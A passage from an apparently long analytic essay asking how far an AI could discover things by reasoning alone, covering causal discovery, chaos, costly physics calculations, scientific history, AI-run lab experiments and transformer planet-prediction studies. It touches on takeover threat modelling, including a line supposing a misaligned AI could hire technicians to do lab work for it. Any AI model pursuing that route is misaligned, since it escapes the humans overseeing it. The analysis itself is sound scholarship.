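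An AI system with broad prior knowledge would often have good reasons for assumptions like these. For example, it could safely assume that rain wets the pavement and not the other way round. Its assumptions would be least reliable where it has little prior knowledge. Hidden common causes are a particular danger because the passive data may contain no sign of them.

### How few experiments may be enough

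An agent that can intervene may not have to do so very often. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, asked how many experiments it takes to find every direct causal link among *N* variables. If each experiment varies only one variable, *N* − 1 experiments are enough, and in the worst case the experimenter needs them all. If the experimenter can vary as many variables as they like at once, each at random and independently of the others, the number falls to

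⌊log₂ *N*⌋ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding down. For 1,000 variables, that is 10 experiments instead of 999.

The saving comes from testing many pairs together. To find the direction of a link between two variables, the experimenter can randomise one and leave the other alone. Randomising both gives no information about the link between them. An experiment that randomises *K* of *N* variables therefore tests *K*(*N* − *K*) pairs for direction, and this product is largest when *K* is half of *N*. Suppose the experimenter labels eight variables in binary from 000 to 111. The first experiment randomises the variables with a 1 in the first place, the second those with a 1 in the second place, and the third those with a 1 in the third. Any two labels differ in at least one place, so these three experiments test every pair. A fourth round, in which the experimenter only observes, shows which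 pairs are directly linked.

A geneticist who can suppress many genes at once may be able to vary half of the variables at random, but someone studying national economies cannot. If the experimenter can vary at most four of the 1,000 variables at a time, the number of experiments needed rises from 10 to 499.

The result also rests on strong assumptions. Eberhardt and colleagues assume that there are no hidden common causes or feedback loops, and that nobody selected the sample in a way that distorts the relations between the variables. The patterns of statistical independence in the data must match the causal links exactly, and each experiment must reveal those patterns without error, as if the sample were infinite. The ten experiments are therefore ten experimental designs, each of which might take a huge number of trials. The saving can disappear if each fixed combination of settings counts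 as a separate experiment. Using this stricter count, Emadi describes systems of 2*m* + 1 variables that need *m* experiments, even if the experimenter may set many variables at once.

Hidden causes make the task harder, but perhaps only slightly. Eberhardt and colleagues conjectured that, even with hidden causes, *N* experiments on single variables would be enough, or 2 log₂ *N* experiments on many variables at once, which is about 20 for 1,000 variables. *Statistical Inference for Causal Discovery under Selection and Latent Variables* (2026) proves that with hidden causes and selection, *N* − 1 single-variable experiments no longer always suffice to identify the causal graph, but *N* do.

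*Intervene, Calibrate, Discover* (2026) reports the same contrast in a small test. A learning system that worked from images recovered the true causal graph when it received 1,800 additional records from interventions, but with the same number of additional passive records it could not determine the direction of six links.

### Other people's experiments

A system that only receives data can still learn from interventions that other people made and recorded. Readers of a published drug trial had no part in running it, but the researchers chose at random who took the drug, so the results show the effect of taking it. A language model's training text contains many reports of interventions, in medical journals, repair manuals, and forum posts by people who replaced a part and found that the noise stopped. The two-lamp problem is solved if the text includes an electrician's report of switching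 one lamp on by hand.

Emadi notes that his impossibility result does not directly apply to a learner that also receives causal diagrams or stories about what caused what. Text can also teach a system how to experiment. Lampinen and Chan (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, found that agents trained only on passive data could learn general strategies for discovering causes, as long as they could intervene during testing. Language models could pick up such strategies from a few worked examples with explanations.

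An AI system cannot learn from text the result of an experiment that nobody has run. The AI system at the dairy wholesaler's cold store can read that worn door seals let in warm air. But suppose the temperature in this store rises on days with many deliveries. The cause may be the open door or the crates of warm milk that come through it, and the store's logs may not be enough to tell which. An employee could probably find out by propping the door open for ten minutes on a quiet day.

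### Chaos

Small errors grow in pinball as they do in weather forecasts, which limits how far ahead a player can predict the ball's path. If the ball hits a round bumper slightly to the left of where the player expected, it leaves at a noticeably different angle, and by the next bumper the error has grown. Suppose each bounce multiplies the error by ten. A player who knows the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre will be a centimetre off after two bounces. Measuring ten times more precisely lets the player predict one more bounce. Even measuring to the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, would add only six, for a total of eight.

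In any chaotic system, halving the initial error extends the forecast by one doubling time, so making it ten times smaller extends the forecast by

log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 doubling times.

If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, instruments ten times as precise extend the forecast by 6.6 days, and instruments a hundred times as precise extend it by 13 days. Extending it by a year would require initial errors about 10⁵⁵ times smaller, which no physical instrument could achieve.

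*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, argues against the assumption that a superintelligence would have practically unlimited powers. Heninger and Johnson imagine a system with any amount of memory and computing power, but subject to the laws of physics. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace suggested that an intellect that knew all the forces and positions in nature could calculate the whole future. Heninger and Johnson reply that nobody can measure the positions perfectly, because quantum mechanics sets a minimum uncertainty, and that chaos can amplify atomic-scale uncertainty until it affects visible events. They say that after about ten days, weather simulations do worse than a guess from historical averages.

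Those averages are a kind of knowledge. Anyone with the records can work out how often it rains in Paris in April, even though nobody can predict whether it will rain there on a given day next spring. A superintelligence might find statistical patterns that people have missed. Heninger and Johnson add that in some chaotic systems even the averages change unpredictably. They also think that chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate over long periods. This is more speculative because, as they acknowledge, researchers have not established whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic.

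However, an agent doesn't need to predict what it can steer. The air in the cold store is turbulent, and no computer could trace the path of a draught through it for an hour, yet an ordinary thermostat keeps the milk at four degrees. To see how this works, let *x* be the distance from some target, and suppose that it doubles every minute if nobody intervenes. An agent measures *x* with an error *e* and pushes back by twice the measured value. A minute later, the distance is

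2*x* − 2(*x* + *e*) = −2*e*.

However long the process continues, the distance never exceeds twice the largest measurement error. Without intervention, it would grow about a thousandfold in ten minutes. A good negotiator works similarly, responding to each answer as it comes instead of planning an hour ahead.

Steering therefore weakens the argument from chaos considerably, but it requires more physical access. The agent has to keep measuring the system and be able to push it quickly and forcefully enough. A compressor can keep a room cold, but no existing machine can hold a storm in place. If the agent can't steer, it can still prepare for several outcomes, just as a shop owner can buy a generator without knowing when the next power cut will come.

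### Equations that take too long to solve

The Schrödinger equation, published in 1926, describes the behaviour of electrons in ordinary materials very accurately. In principle, anyone who knows it could calculate the properties of a new material without doing experiments. One such property is the band gap, a range of energies that the electrons in a material cannot have. It determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell can absorb.

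The difficulty is that electrons repel each other, so the equation does not split into a separate small problem for each electron. A direct solution has to store a number for every combination of places where the electrons might be. Suppose the computer allows only ten positions in each of the three directions of space, or 1,000 places per electron. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the basic unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them, which gives

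1,000²⁸ = 10⁸⁴

combinations, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Titanium dioxide, the white pigment in paint, has 76 electrons in the repeating unit of its commonest crystal form, and the number rises to 10²²⁸. Because electrons are all alike, many of these combinations are equivalent, but what remains is still far too much for any computer's memory.

Physicists therefore solve easier equations that approximate the real one. In the local density approximation (LDA), they work with the average density of electrons and treat the surroundings of each point as a uniform cloud. The computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons. A more accurate method, GW, models the interactions in more detail, and its computing time grows with the fourth power. Suppose a supercomputer needs one minute for LDA and 100 minutes for GW when there are 100 electrons. Larger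 problems would then take the following times.

| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

The extra time improves accuracy but does not guarantee it. LDA can underestimate a band gap by half or more. In 2006 the physicists Mark van Schilfgaarde, Takao Kotani and Sergey Faleev compared a refined version of GW with measured band gaps. The agreement was mostly very good, but the results were off by about 7% for calcium oxide, 11% for zinc oxide and 8% for diamond, which has an extremely simple structure. They needed laboratory measurements to establish the size of these errors. Machine learning can speed up such work, but a model trained on approximate calculations tends to reproduce their errors, and training a model on measurements requires someone to take the measurements first.

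Even an exact solution would describe an ideal crystal. The band gap of a real block of silicon also depends on its impurities, temperature and pressure, so a physicist would have to examine the block before calculating its gap. Physicists therefore often use simulation to narrow down which materials to test. A fast calculation might eliminate nine-tenths of several thousand candidates and a slower one most of the rest, and then a laboratory makes and measures the few that remain.

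An agent can choose problems that avoid the hard calculation, since a problem that is intractable in general may still have many easy cases. Someone who wants to build solar cells needs one material that works, not a prediction of every material's band gap to within 1%. A fairly wide range of gaps will do, so an error of 10% often doesn't matter. They could also use a material whose gap people have already measured. A very capable system might also find much better approximations, since nobody has shown that the present ones are close to the best possible.

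In *Can AI Solve Science?*, the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram argues that such choices have limits. He thinks many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that working out their state after a million steps takes about as much computation as the systems themselves perform. One example is rule 30, a simple rule for colouring a row of cells black or white according to the colours in the row above, which produces a pattern that looks largely random. Wolfram also trained a neural network on 32 million examples of a similar system. It predicted the simple parts of the pattern well but got the complicated parts only vaguely right.

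Wolfram accepts that every such system also has "pockets of computational reducibility", aspects that one can predict with little effort, and that science has mostly concentrated on these. He thinks science cannot study only these pockets, because scientists often cannot choose their problems. That is a good argument against the hope that AI will solve all of science, but it is weaker when applied to an agent with a single goal, which may have many ways to reach it. His general claim also rests on a principle about the equivalence of computations that he proposes but has not proved. Even where there is no shortcut, a fast computer can work through the steps sooner than the system itself does, which is how forecasters can calculate tomorrow's weather today.

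An agent has the least freedom when its goal concerns one particular thing, such as the compressor already in the cold store. An agent that is free to choose a material still has to check whether the easy calculation was accurate enough for the one it picked. This usually requires making a sample and measuring it, which takes some physical access, though far less than testing thousands of candidates.

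## Cases from science: when reasoning replaced experiments and when it did not

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he criticizes a scenario in which an AI becomes smarter than people and invents advanced nanotechnology within days. Kelly imagines such an AI appearing in February 2045 and says "not much" would happen the next day.

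Kelly argues that nobody has enough data to work out how cells age, and that an AI couldn't fill the gap by reading every paper ever published. The missing data has to come from experiments on living things, which take days, months or years because cells need time to grow and divide. Similarly, he argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a collider to learn anything new about subatomic particles. An AI could run a simulated cell very fast, but someone would have to check the simulation against real cells, which are slow. Kelly accepts that AI will speed science up, perhaps a great deal, but denies that discoveries would come as fast as an AI can think.

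### How much faster research could go

Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of this. In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* they compare research to a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours on horseback and one hour in the store. A car ten times as fast as the horse brings the trip down to

2/10 + 1 = 1.2 hours,

which makes it 2.5 times as fast, not ten. Even an infinitely fast car would leave the hour in the store, so no vehicle could make the trip more than three times as fast. Computer engineers call the general rule Amdahl's law. If someone speeds up a share *p* of a job by a factor *k*, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

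1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*k*).

Suppose a year-long research project consists of 36 weeks of thinking and eight two-week tests, run one after another. A system that thinks a thousand times faster than people would finish the thinking in about six hours but would still wait 16 weeks for the tests, so the project would go only about three times as fast.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that more thought can also reduce the waiting. They list several ways it can do so, and the imaginary project shows how much time each would save.

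| Way to reduce the waiting | Waiting left | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Find half the answers in old data | 8 weeks | Somebody has already measured the right things |
| Use a substitute test that takes one day | 8 days | The substitute agrees with the real test |
| Run all eight tests at once | 2 weeks | Eight sets of equipment, and no test that depends on another's result |
| Combine the eight into one complicated test | 2 weeks | A way to untangle the results |
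| Build something that works whatever the answers are | None | The true answers are among those the builder considered |

They also suggest running many quick, unreliable tests instead of a slow, reliable one. If each quick test is right 70% of the time and the tests err independently, the majority of fifteen tests is right 95% of the time. But running more tests doesn't correct a flaw they all share, so fifteen experiments on mice can all give the wrong answer about humans.

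Many of the methods on this list save time but don't reduce the physical access needed. Running eight tests at once, for example, requires just as many tests and more equipment. A system with little access to the world would have to rely mainly on old data and on designs that work under several theories.

### General relativity and the data behind it

Einstein's theory of gravity is the main historical case that Yudkowsky and Soares offer. In November 1915 Einstein found that his new equations accounted for the 43 arcseconds a century by which the rotation of Mercury's orbit exceeds Newton's prediction. Four years later the British astronomers Frank Dyson and Arthur Eddington organised expeditions to photograph stars near the Sun during an eclipse, to test whether the Sun's gravity bent starlight as the theory predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that careful thinkers didn't need the photographs.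 Scientists give a theory less credit for explaining old data because people are good at adjusting theories to fit what they already know, but Yudkowsky and Soares think a better reasoner could do without this precaution.

That is a good argument, because Bayes' rule contains no term for the date of an observation. A fit to old data is weak evidence if the theorist could have made the theory fit almost anything, but Einstein's equations had no adjustable number he could have tuned to Mercury. Old data also helped him reject a mistake. In 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso calculated Mercury's motion from an earlier version of the theory and got only 18 arcseconds.

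Einstein could do this at his desk because a long telescope record of Mercury already existed. The astronomer Le Verrier's 1859 estimate had drawn on timings of the planet's passages across the Sun going back to 1697. The case therefore shows that a strong reasoner can learn more from an existing record than the people who made it did. It does not show that a few frames of a falling apple would be enough.

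Yudkowsky and Soares write that the theory waited eight years for a test on new data, but they don't say when the wait began. Einstein completed the theory in November 1915, only three and a half years before the eclipse of May 1919. Eight years fits if they are counting from 1911, when he published an early prediction that the Sun bends starlight. But that prediction was half as large as the one he made in 1915. A German expedition went to Crimea to photograph the eclipse of 1914, but the outbreak of war stopped it. Clear photographs would have contradicted Einstein's published number. So the prediction awaiting a test was wrong for about half of the eight years, and Einstein corrected it by further thought before observations of an eclipse could reveal the error. This correction supports Yudkowsky and Soares, although it is also a reason for caution about theories that look right before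 a test.

They overstate how precisely the eclipse measurements agreed with the theory. Einstein's final prediction was that light passing the edge of the Sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds, and the expedition measured 1.98 and 1.61 at its two sites. These results still made the older value of about 0.87 look unlikely.

They add that a faster civilization could have tested the theory sooner by observing the effects of black holes, or in less than a day with clocks on satellites. Both methods would take less time but require more equipment. The satellite test needs a space programme, whereas the eclipse test needed telescopes, photographic plates and two sea voyages.

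Yudkowsky and Soares also use satellites as their example of a design that works under two theories. According to special and general relativity, a clock on a GPS satellite gains about 38 microseconds a day relative to a clock on the ground. Light travels more than 11 kilometres in 38 microseconds, so ignoring the effect would soon make the system useless. Yudkowsky and Soares describe satellites with two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. In the usual account there was one clock, on a test satellite launched in 1977, with a correction that engineers could switch on. They left it off for about three weeks, saw the clock drift roughly as predicted, and then switched it on. Allowing for both theories was easy because there were only two possibilities and everyone knew what they were.

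### Neptune, Vulcan and the choice of cases

Le Verrier's own career shows the risk of judging from successes like Einstein's. In 1846 he worked out from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that an unseen planet must be pulling on it. Astronomers in Berlin searched with a telescope and found Neptune within one degree of the position he had predicted. When he found that Mercury's orbit was irregular too, he used the same reasoning to propose another unseen planet, or a group of small bodies, closer to the Sun. People named the planet Vulcan and searched for it for decades, but it doesn't exist.

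Le Verrier used the same method on the same kind of data to predict two planets, Neptune and Vulcan, and at the time the argument for Vulcan looked about as good as the one for Neptune. Telescope observations showed that only Neptune existed. Anyone who compiles cases of successful reasoning today knows these results, and so includes Neptune and leaves out Vulcan. Such cases prove that reasoning sometimes makes an experiment unnecessary, but they can't show how often it does, or whether the reasoner could have known in advance that the experiment was unnecessary.

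Estimating that requires a list of predictions made before anyone knew the results. Medicine has something close to such a list, because companies have to test a drug in people before they can sell it. By the usual estimate, about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials are never approved. Some fail for commercial reasons, but many turn out to be ineffective or unsafe, even though experts had studied them for years and tested them in animals. This supports Kelly's view for living bodies. A better reasoner might predict more accurately, but the human record gives no reason to expect that it could skip the trials.

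### The genome and the shapes of proteins

The Human Genome Project, which set out in 1990 to read the full sequence of human DNA, is the other historical example in the online companion. Planners expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. Yudkowsky and Soares report that it finished two years early and $300 million under budget, because researchers kept identifying what was slowing them down and working on it.

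Those savings come to 13% of the time and 10% of the money. The change of pace within the project is more impressive. Researchers mapped most of the genome in a burst that came somewhat before the final two years, where Yudkowsky and Soares place it. The draft announced in June 2000 already covered about 90% of the genome. Better machines and methods let researchers read DNA faster but did not remove the need to read it. The 2003 version left out about 8% of the genome, mostly long repetitive stretches, which other scientists published only in 2022, using machines that could read much longer pieces at a time.

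Computation has come closer to replacing experiments in finding the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of small units that folds into a particular shape, and finding one shape by experiment could take months or years. In the scenario that Kelly mocks, an AI solves protein folding in a few hours. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, now predicts the shapes of many proteins in minutes, often about as accurately as a laboratory measurement.

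DeepMind said in 2020 that it had trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 known protein structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that laboratories had been adding to since 1971. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* points out that AlphaFold owes its strength to this narrow, specialised data. The test that made AlphaFold famous also depended on laboratories, because the organisers compared its predictions with structures that experimenters had worked out but not yet published.

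AlphaFold is weakest where the archive contains little relevant data. It can't give a reliable shape for parts of a protein that have no fixed shape, it tends to return a single form for proteins that switch between several, and it is poor at predicting the effect of changing one amino acid. It also does worse on proteins with few known relatives. It gives a confidence score for each part of a prediction, so a biologist can often tell which parts need an experiment. Because other people spent half a century doing laboratory work, a new system could use AlphaFold or its published predictions without going near a laboratory, and in that sense it would need much less physical access than before.

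### AI models that design molecules and mixtures

Work on protein binders gives a rough measure of how many tests better predictions can save. A binder is a small protein that attaches to a chosen target, as many medicines do. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic had its Claude models design binders for 15 targets. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that more than 20% of the designs worked. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that two outside firms made and tested the designs, and gives Anthropic's figure for the typical success rate in the field, 10 to 15%. Finding one working design takes five tests on average at a 20% success rate, compared with seven to ten at the typical rate.

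Success rates for individual targets ranged from 0% to 90%. Because the company published the failures along with the successes, this is better evidence than a single striking result. The tests still took weeks, and without them nobody would have known which designs worked.

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks went further and let a model choose the experiments. They connected GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025, to a laboratory in Boston where robots move and measure samples. They wanted to lower the cost of making proteins in a mixture of extracted cell machinery, without living cells. GPT-5 proposed mixtures, the robots tested them, and the results went back to the model for the next round. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that the robots tested about 36,000 mixtures in six months, 29,527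 of them in the six main rounds. The best one made a standard test protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698.

One mixture took about 20 hours to react, and faster thinking couldn't shorten that. One after another, 36,000 mixtures would have taken

36,000 × 20 hours = 720,000 hours,

or 82 years. The robots got through them in half a year by running hundreds at a time. This confirms what Yudkowsky and Soares say about parallel tests, but the model needed an enormous number of trials to find its improvement. Prior knowledge did save some effort. GPT-5 had suggested several ingredients that were important to the previous record before anyone gave it the paper describing them.

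People did a good deal of the work. They prepared and loaded the ingredients, wrote the instructions that the robots followed, and changed some of the stock solutions when early results varied too much. Between the second and third rounds of feedback, they improved the cell extract and the DNA, and gave the model internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper on the previous record. Performance then jumped. Smith and colleagues attribute the jump to all these changes together, so it is unclear how much of it came from the model.

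The published costs suggest that GPT-5 was responsible for only part of the 40% fall in cost per gram. The old mixture cost $1,676 a litre and yielded 2.4 grams, while the new one cost about $1,283 a litre and yielded 3.04 grams, or $422 a gram. Only about $65 of the $393 difference per litre came from the ingredients GPT-5 varied. Most of the rest came from using less cell extract and less DNA, which went into the new mixtures in standard amounts. The higher yield accounts for nearly half of the improvement in cost per gram, and GPT-5's mixtures probably contributed to it, along with the better extract and DNA. Smith and colleagues also calculated the old cost from another laboratory's published results, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the laboratories.

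They then tried one of the leading mixtures on twelve other proteins. A standard test clearly showed six of them, and a more sensitive test detected nine. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) lists the reliance on a single protein as a limitation and says that laboratory work still needs experienced operators. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which might need fewer trials but would not make the reactions any faster.

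### Discoveries in existing databases

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced a discovery that had started from existing data alone. Biologists have deposited billions of gene sequences in public databases but know the function of only a fraction of the genes. The company had about 950 copies of Claude search for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*, the agents took about 21 hours to find more than 200,000 of these enzymes and narrow them down to 20 candidates. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes the best candidate, an enzyme from large viruses that infect bacteria. Claude had noticed a long series of repeated DNA sequences beside the enzyme's gene. The arrangement resembled CRISPR, a bacterial defence system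 that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes.

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) said that Claude had worked "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected that his group had been studying the same system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, says that he came across the enzymes in 2022 and is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that includes them. He had also shared drafts of his unpublished work with Claude. He was particularly struck that Claude had shown that the viruses produce RNA from the repeats by reusing measurements from a 2022 experiment, which his group had analysed a year before Claude did.

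Anthropic answered that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists couldn't read those conversations. Mestre told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News, that he couldn't prove his work had reached the model. He thought it more likely that Anthropic's scientists had given the search more prior knowledge and direction than the word "autonomous" suggests. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, the company has conceded that earlier research had identified the enzyme, and claims only to have discovered the repeats beside it.

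The dispute matters a great deal for judging how much Claude can do without help, because Claude would have inferred less from the sequences if it had already seen the answer or if experts had steered it. It matters less for judging what the databases contain, because Mestre's group, if he is right, also found the pattern largely by analysing existing data. On either account, the databases held a pattern that few people had noticed. Neither account covers what the system does in the virus. Anthropic's scientists are doing laboratory work to find out, and in late October Anthropic still described the system's function as unknown.

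A second result from the same company shows more clearly what was learned from a search and what was learned from the experiments after it. Vaults are barrel-shaped particles in human and animal cells. Scientists discovered them in 1986 and still do not agree on their purpose. Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026), a Hungarian article based on reporting in *Science*, describes how Anthropic's researchers used Claude to search 15 billion proteins for relatives of the main vault protein. They found some in bacteria and in viruses that infect bacteria. When they tried to produce the candidates, they were able to purify fifteen, and seven of those assembled into vault-like particles.

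So more than half of those fifteen did not form particles in the laboratory, although the search had picked them all as similar. The biochemist Edward Marcotte, who was not involved, said that earlier studies had already found hints of such proteins in bacteria, and that the real advance was showing by experiment that they form particles. The purpose of vaults is still unknown. Leonard Rome, who discovered them and recently became an adviser to the project, found it hard to say how to divide the credit between Claude and the company's money.

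### Advice without practised hands

An AI system that has no robots could try to work through people. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI advice helps people who have never learned laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI models, while the other could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the usual safety filters off. For eight weeks, participants worked alone on virology tasks in a well-equipped laboratory, where nobody showed them how to do the work.

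Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Chance could easily have produced this difference. The AI group got further through the intermediate steps, and when Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean the models made success less likely, to 2.62.

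So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Even if ten people in the AI group had finished, twice the five who finished without AI, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The models tested are unlikely to have had a very large effect, but stronger ones have appeared since. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance, so they could not choose it after seeing the results.

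Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. That makes sense if much of the difficulty was in handling materials and equipment, which is easier to learn by watching than by reading. The models also gave wrong answers to some technical questions, and novices would struggle to notice the errors. Ginkgo's robots and staff could already carry out what GPT-5 proposed, whereas the people in the trial had to learn the work as they did it. A misaligned AI that could hire trained technicians would avoid much of this problem. The novices also decided what to ask, so the trial did not test what an AI could achieve by directing the work, asking for photographs and correcting each step.

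## Controlled experiments: what models learn from data they did not choose

Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of the planets without knowing what moved them. He had found that each orbit is an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Nearly eighty years later, Newton's laws explained the ellipses, as well as tides, cannonballs and falling apples. An AI model that learns to predict from passive data might get only as far as Kepler did. It would forecast well while conditions stayed the same, but it would be poor at predicting the effects of an intervention. Researchers can test for this by training models on simulated worlds whose laws they wrote.

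### A planet predictor without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. Each had one sun and up to ten planets that moved by Newton's laws, except that the planets did not pull on each other. The model received only the planets' positions, recorded every week or every six months, and had to predict the next ones. Positions were rounded to a grid with 7,000 steps along each axis, each step about two million kilometres wide and represented by its own symbol, or token. The training data contained 20 billion tokens, and the model had 109 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is tiny by current standards. Even so, its predictions for new solar systems scored above 0.9999 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

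Vafa and colleagues then trained the model a little further to output the force on a planet. Under Newton's law, that force is proportional to *m*₁ · *m*₂ / *r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are now the masses of the planet and sun, and *r* is the distance between them. For our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the model did badly on the rest. To find out what rule its answers followed, they trained it on forces from about 10,000 systems and had a program search for the formula that best fitted its output. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)), which doesn't involve distance. The same search found Newton's law in the output of a comparison method that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

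A sceptic could object that the task was unfair, because a planet's own mass has no effect on its orbit. If *M* is the mass of the sun and *m* that of the planet, then

*m* · *a* = *G* · *M* · *m* / *r*², so *a* = *G* · *M* / *r*².

A heavy planet and a light one can follow the same path because the planet's mass cancels out, so the path doesn't reveal how strong the force on either of them is. Vafa and colleagues took several precautions that meet most of this objection. For our solar system, they rescaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, which removes the effect of the planet's mass. For the formula search, they revealed the force at two points in every test system. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose movements do reveal the ratio between the masses. The resulting formula was still wrong, with a force that shrank exponentially with distance and ignored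 one of the two masses.

### The inductive bias probe

Many rules can fit the same few examples, so a learning system that generalises from them has to favour some rules over others. This preference is its inductive bias. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a model that had learned Newton's mechanics should favour rules that depend on the mechanical state, meaning the masses, relative positions and velocities. They built the inductive bias probe to test for this.

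The probe is easiest to follow in a toy world where a counter moves along a line of five positions. The model receives only the moves: left, right or stay. If the counter starts at the left end, "right, left, right" and "stay, stay, right" both take it to the second position. The experimenters label each position 0 or 1 at random, show the model 100 labelled sequences and have it label others. They do this with 100 random labellings and calculate two quantities:

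respecting state = P(same label | same position),

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same label | different positions).

After rescaling, a score of 1 is perfect on both measures, and 0 means the model's labels carry no information about the position. The transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68, although its top-rated next move was always legal. An LSTM, an older type of network that processes a sequence one step at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92, so the network's design made a large difference.

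The results for the board game Othello were worse. A transformer trained on millions of games scored 0.70 and 0.62, while an untrained one scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves had not helped the model use the board for new tasks. When Vafa and colleagues trained a model to draw the board, it often got the pieces wrong but kept the set of legal moves correct, because its original task had required only knowing which moves were legal.

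In the planetary experiment, the researchers made 100 copies of the model and trained each on 100 examples of a simple function of the mechanical state. The copies tended to give similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state. The model had apparently learned rules of thumb that worked for forecasting. Such rules would be good enough to predict the planets' positions, but nobody could use them to steer a probe past Jupiter.

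### Three changes that produced a Newtonian model

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues at Stanford (2026) traced the failure to the model's design. They first looked at how the trained model represented space. Each of the 7,000 steps had started as an arbitrary symbol, so neighbouring places were initially no more related in the model than two random words. Training only partly corrected this. The best linear estimate of the true coordinates from the model's symbols scored 0.86 out of 1, and a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds.

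In small experiments on simple waves, Liu and colleagues measured how the quality of this internal map, *R*², depended on the number of symbols *V* and the number of training tokens *D*. The shortfall was roughly

1 − *R*² ≈ 0.52 · *V*^1.33 / *D*^1.15.

By this formula, a map with ten times as many symbols needs about 14 times as much data to be equally good. Their first change was to give the model plain numerical coordinates, so it no longer had to learn a map.

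With plain coordinates, errors built up over long forecasts because the model had to use its own slightly wrong predictions as input. Eventually the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. The second change was to add small random errors to the past positions during training, so that the model learned to cope with errors in its input.

The model now predicted orbits well, but it did so in Kepler's way, by continuing an ellipse. With 100 past positions available, its internal activity encoded the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly (0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). Liu and colleagues then limited the model to the last two positions. In Newton's mechanics two are enough, because over a short time step the last two positions and the current acceleration determine the next position. Without a long curve to continue, the model came to encode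 the force at 0.999, and its encoding of the ellipse dropped to about 0.9.

The three changes express very general assumptions, such as that nearby places are alike and that the immediate future depends on the immediate past. None is specific to gravity, yet they achieved what training on 20 billion tokens had not. This is good evidence that prior knowledge can be more useful than a great deal of extra data, as one would expect from Bayesian reasoning.

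But the prior knowledge in this case came from physicists. Liu and colleagues tried a memory of two positions because they knew the form of Newton's equation. Models with longer memories made better long-range forecasts, because fitting a whole ellipse evens out the errors in single positions. A developer who kept whichever model predicted best would therefore have kept Kepler's. A learner needs some further reason to prefer Newton's, such as a preference for short laws or an interest in things other than planets.

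Their simulated world was also simpler than the original. Every planet orbited an identical sun, so the acceleration depended only on position and the model never had to infer a mass. They found the force by searching the network for a quantity they already knew about. They also point out that a network can represent force internally without having written down a law.

### Models that have read only old books

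An ordinary language model's training text states Newton's law, so it is hard to tell whether the model could have discovered the law itself. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a small experiment on the difference between remembering and judging. A language model with 20 billion parameters had to decide which of two rival explanations reinterpreted the existing theory, as Einstein's did with Lorentz's equations. It was right in 87% of 60 trials when the descriptions used the real names, but when neutral labels replaced them it was right in 48%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

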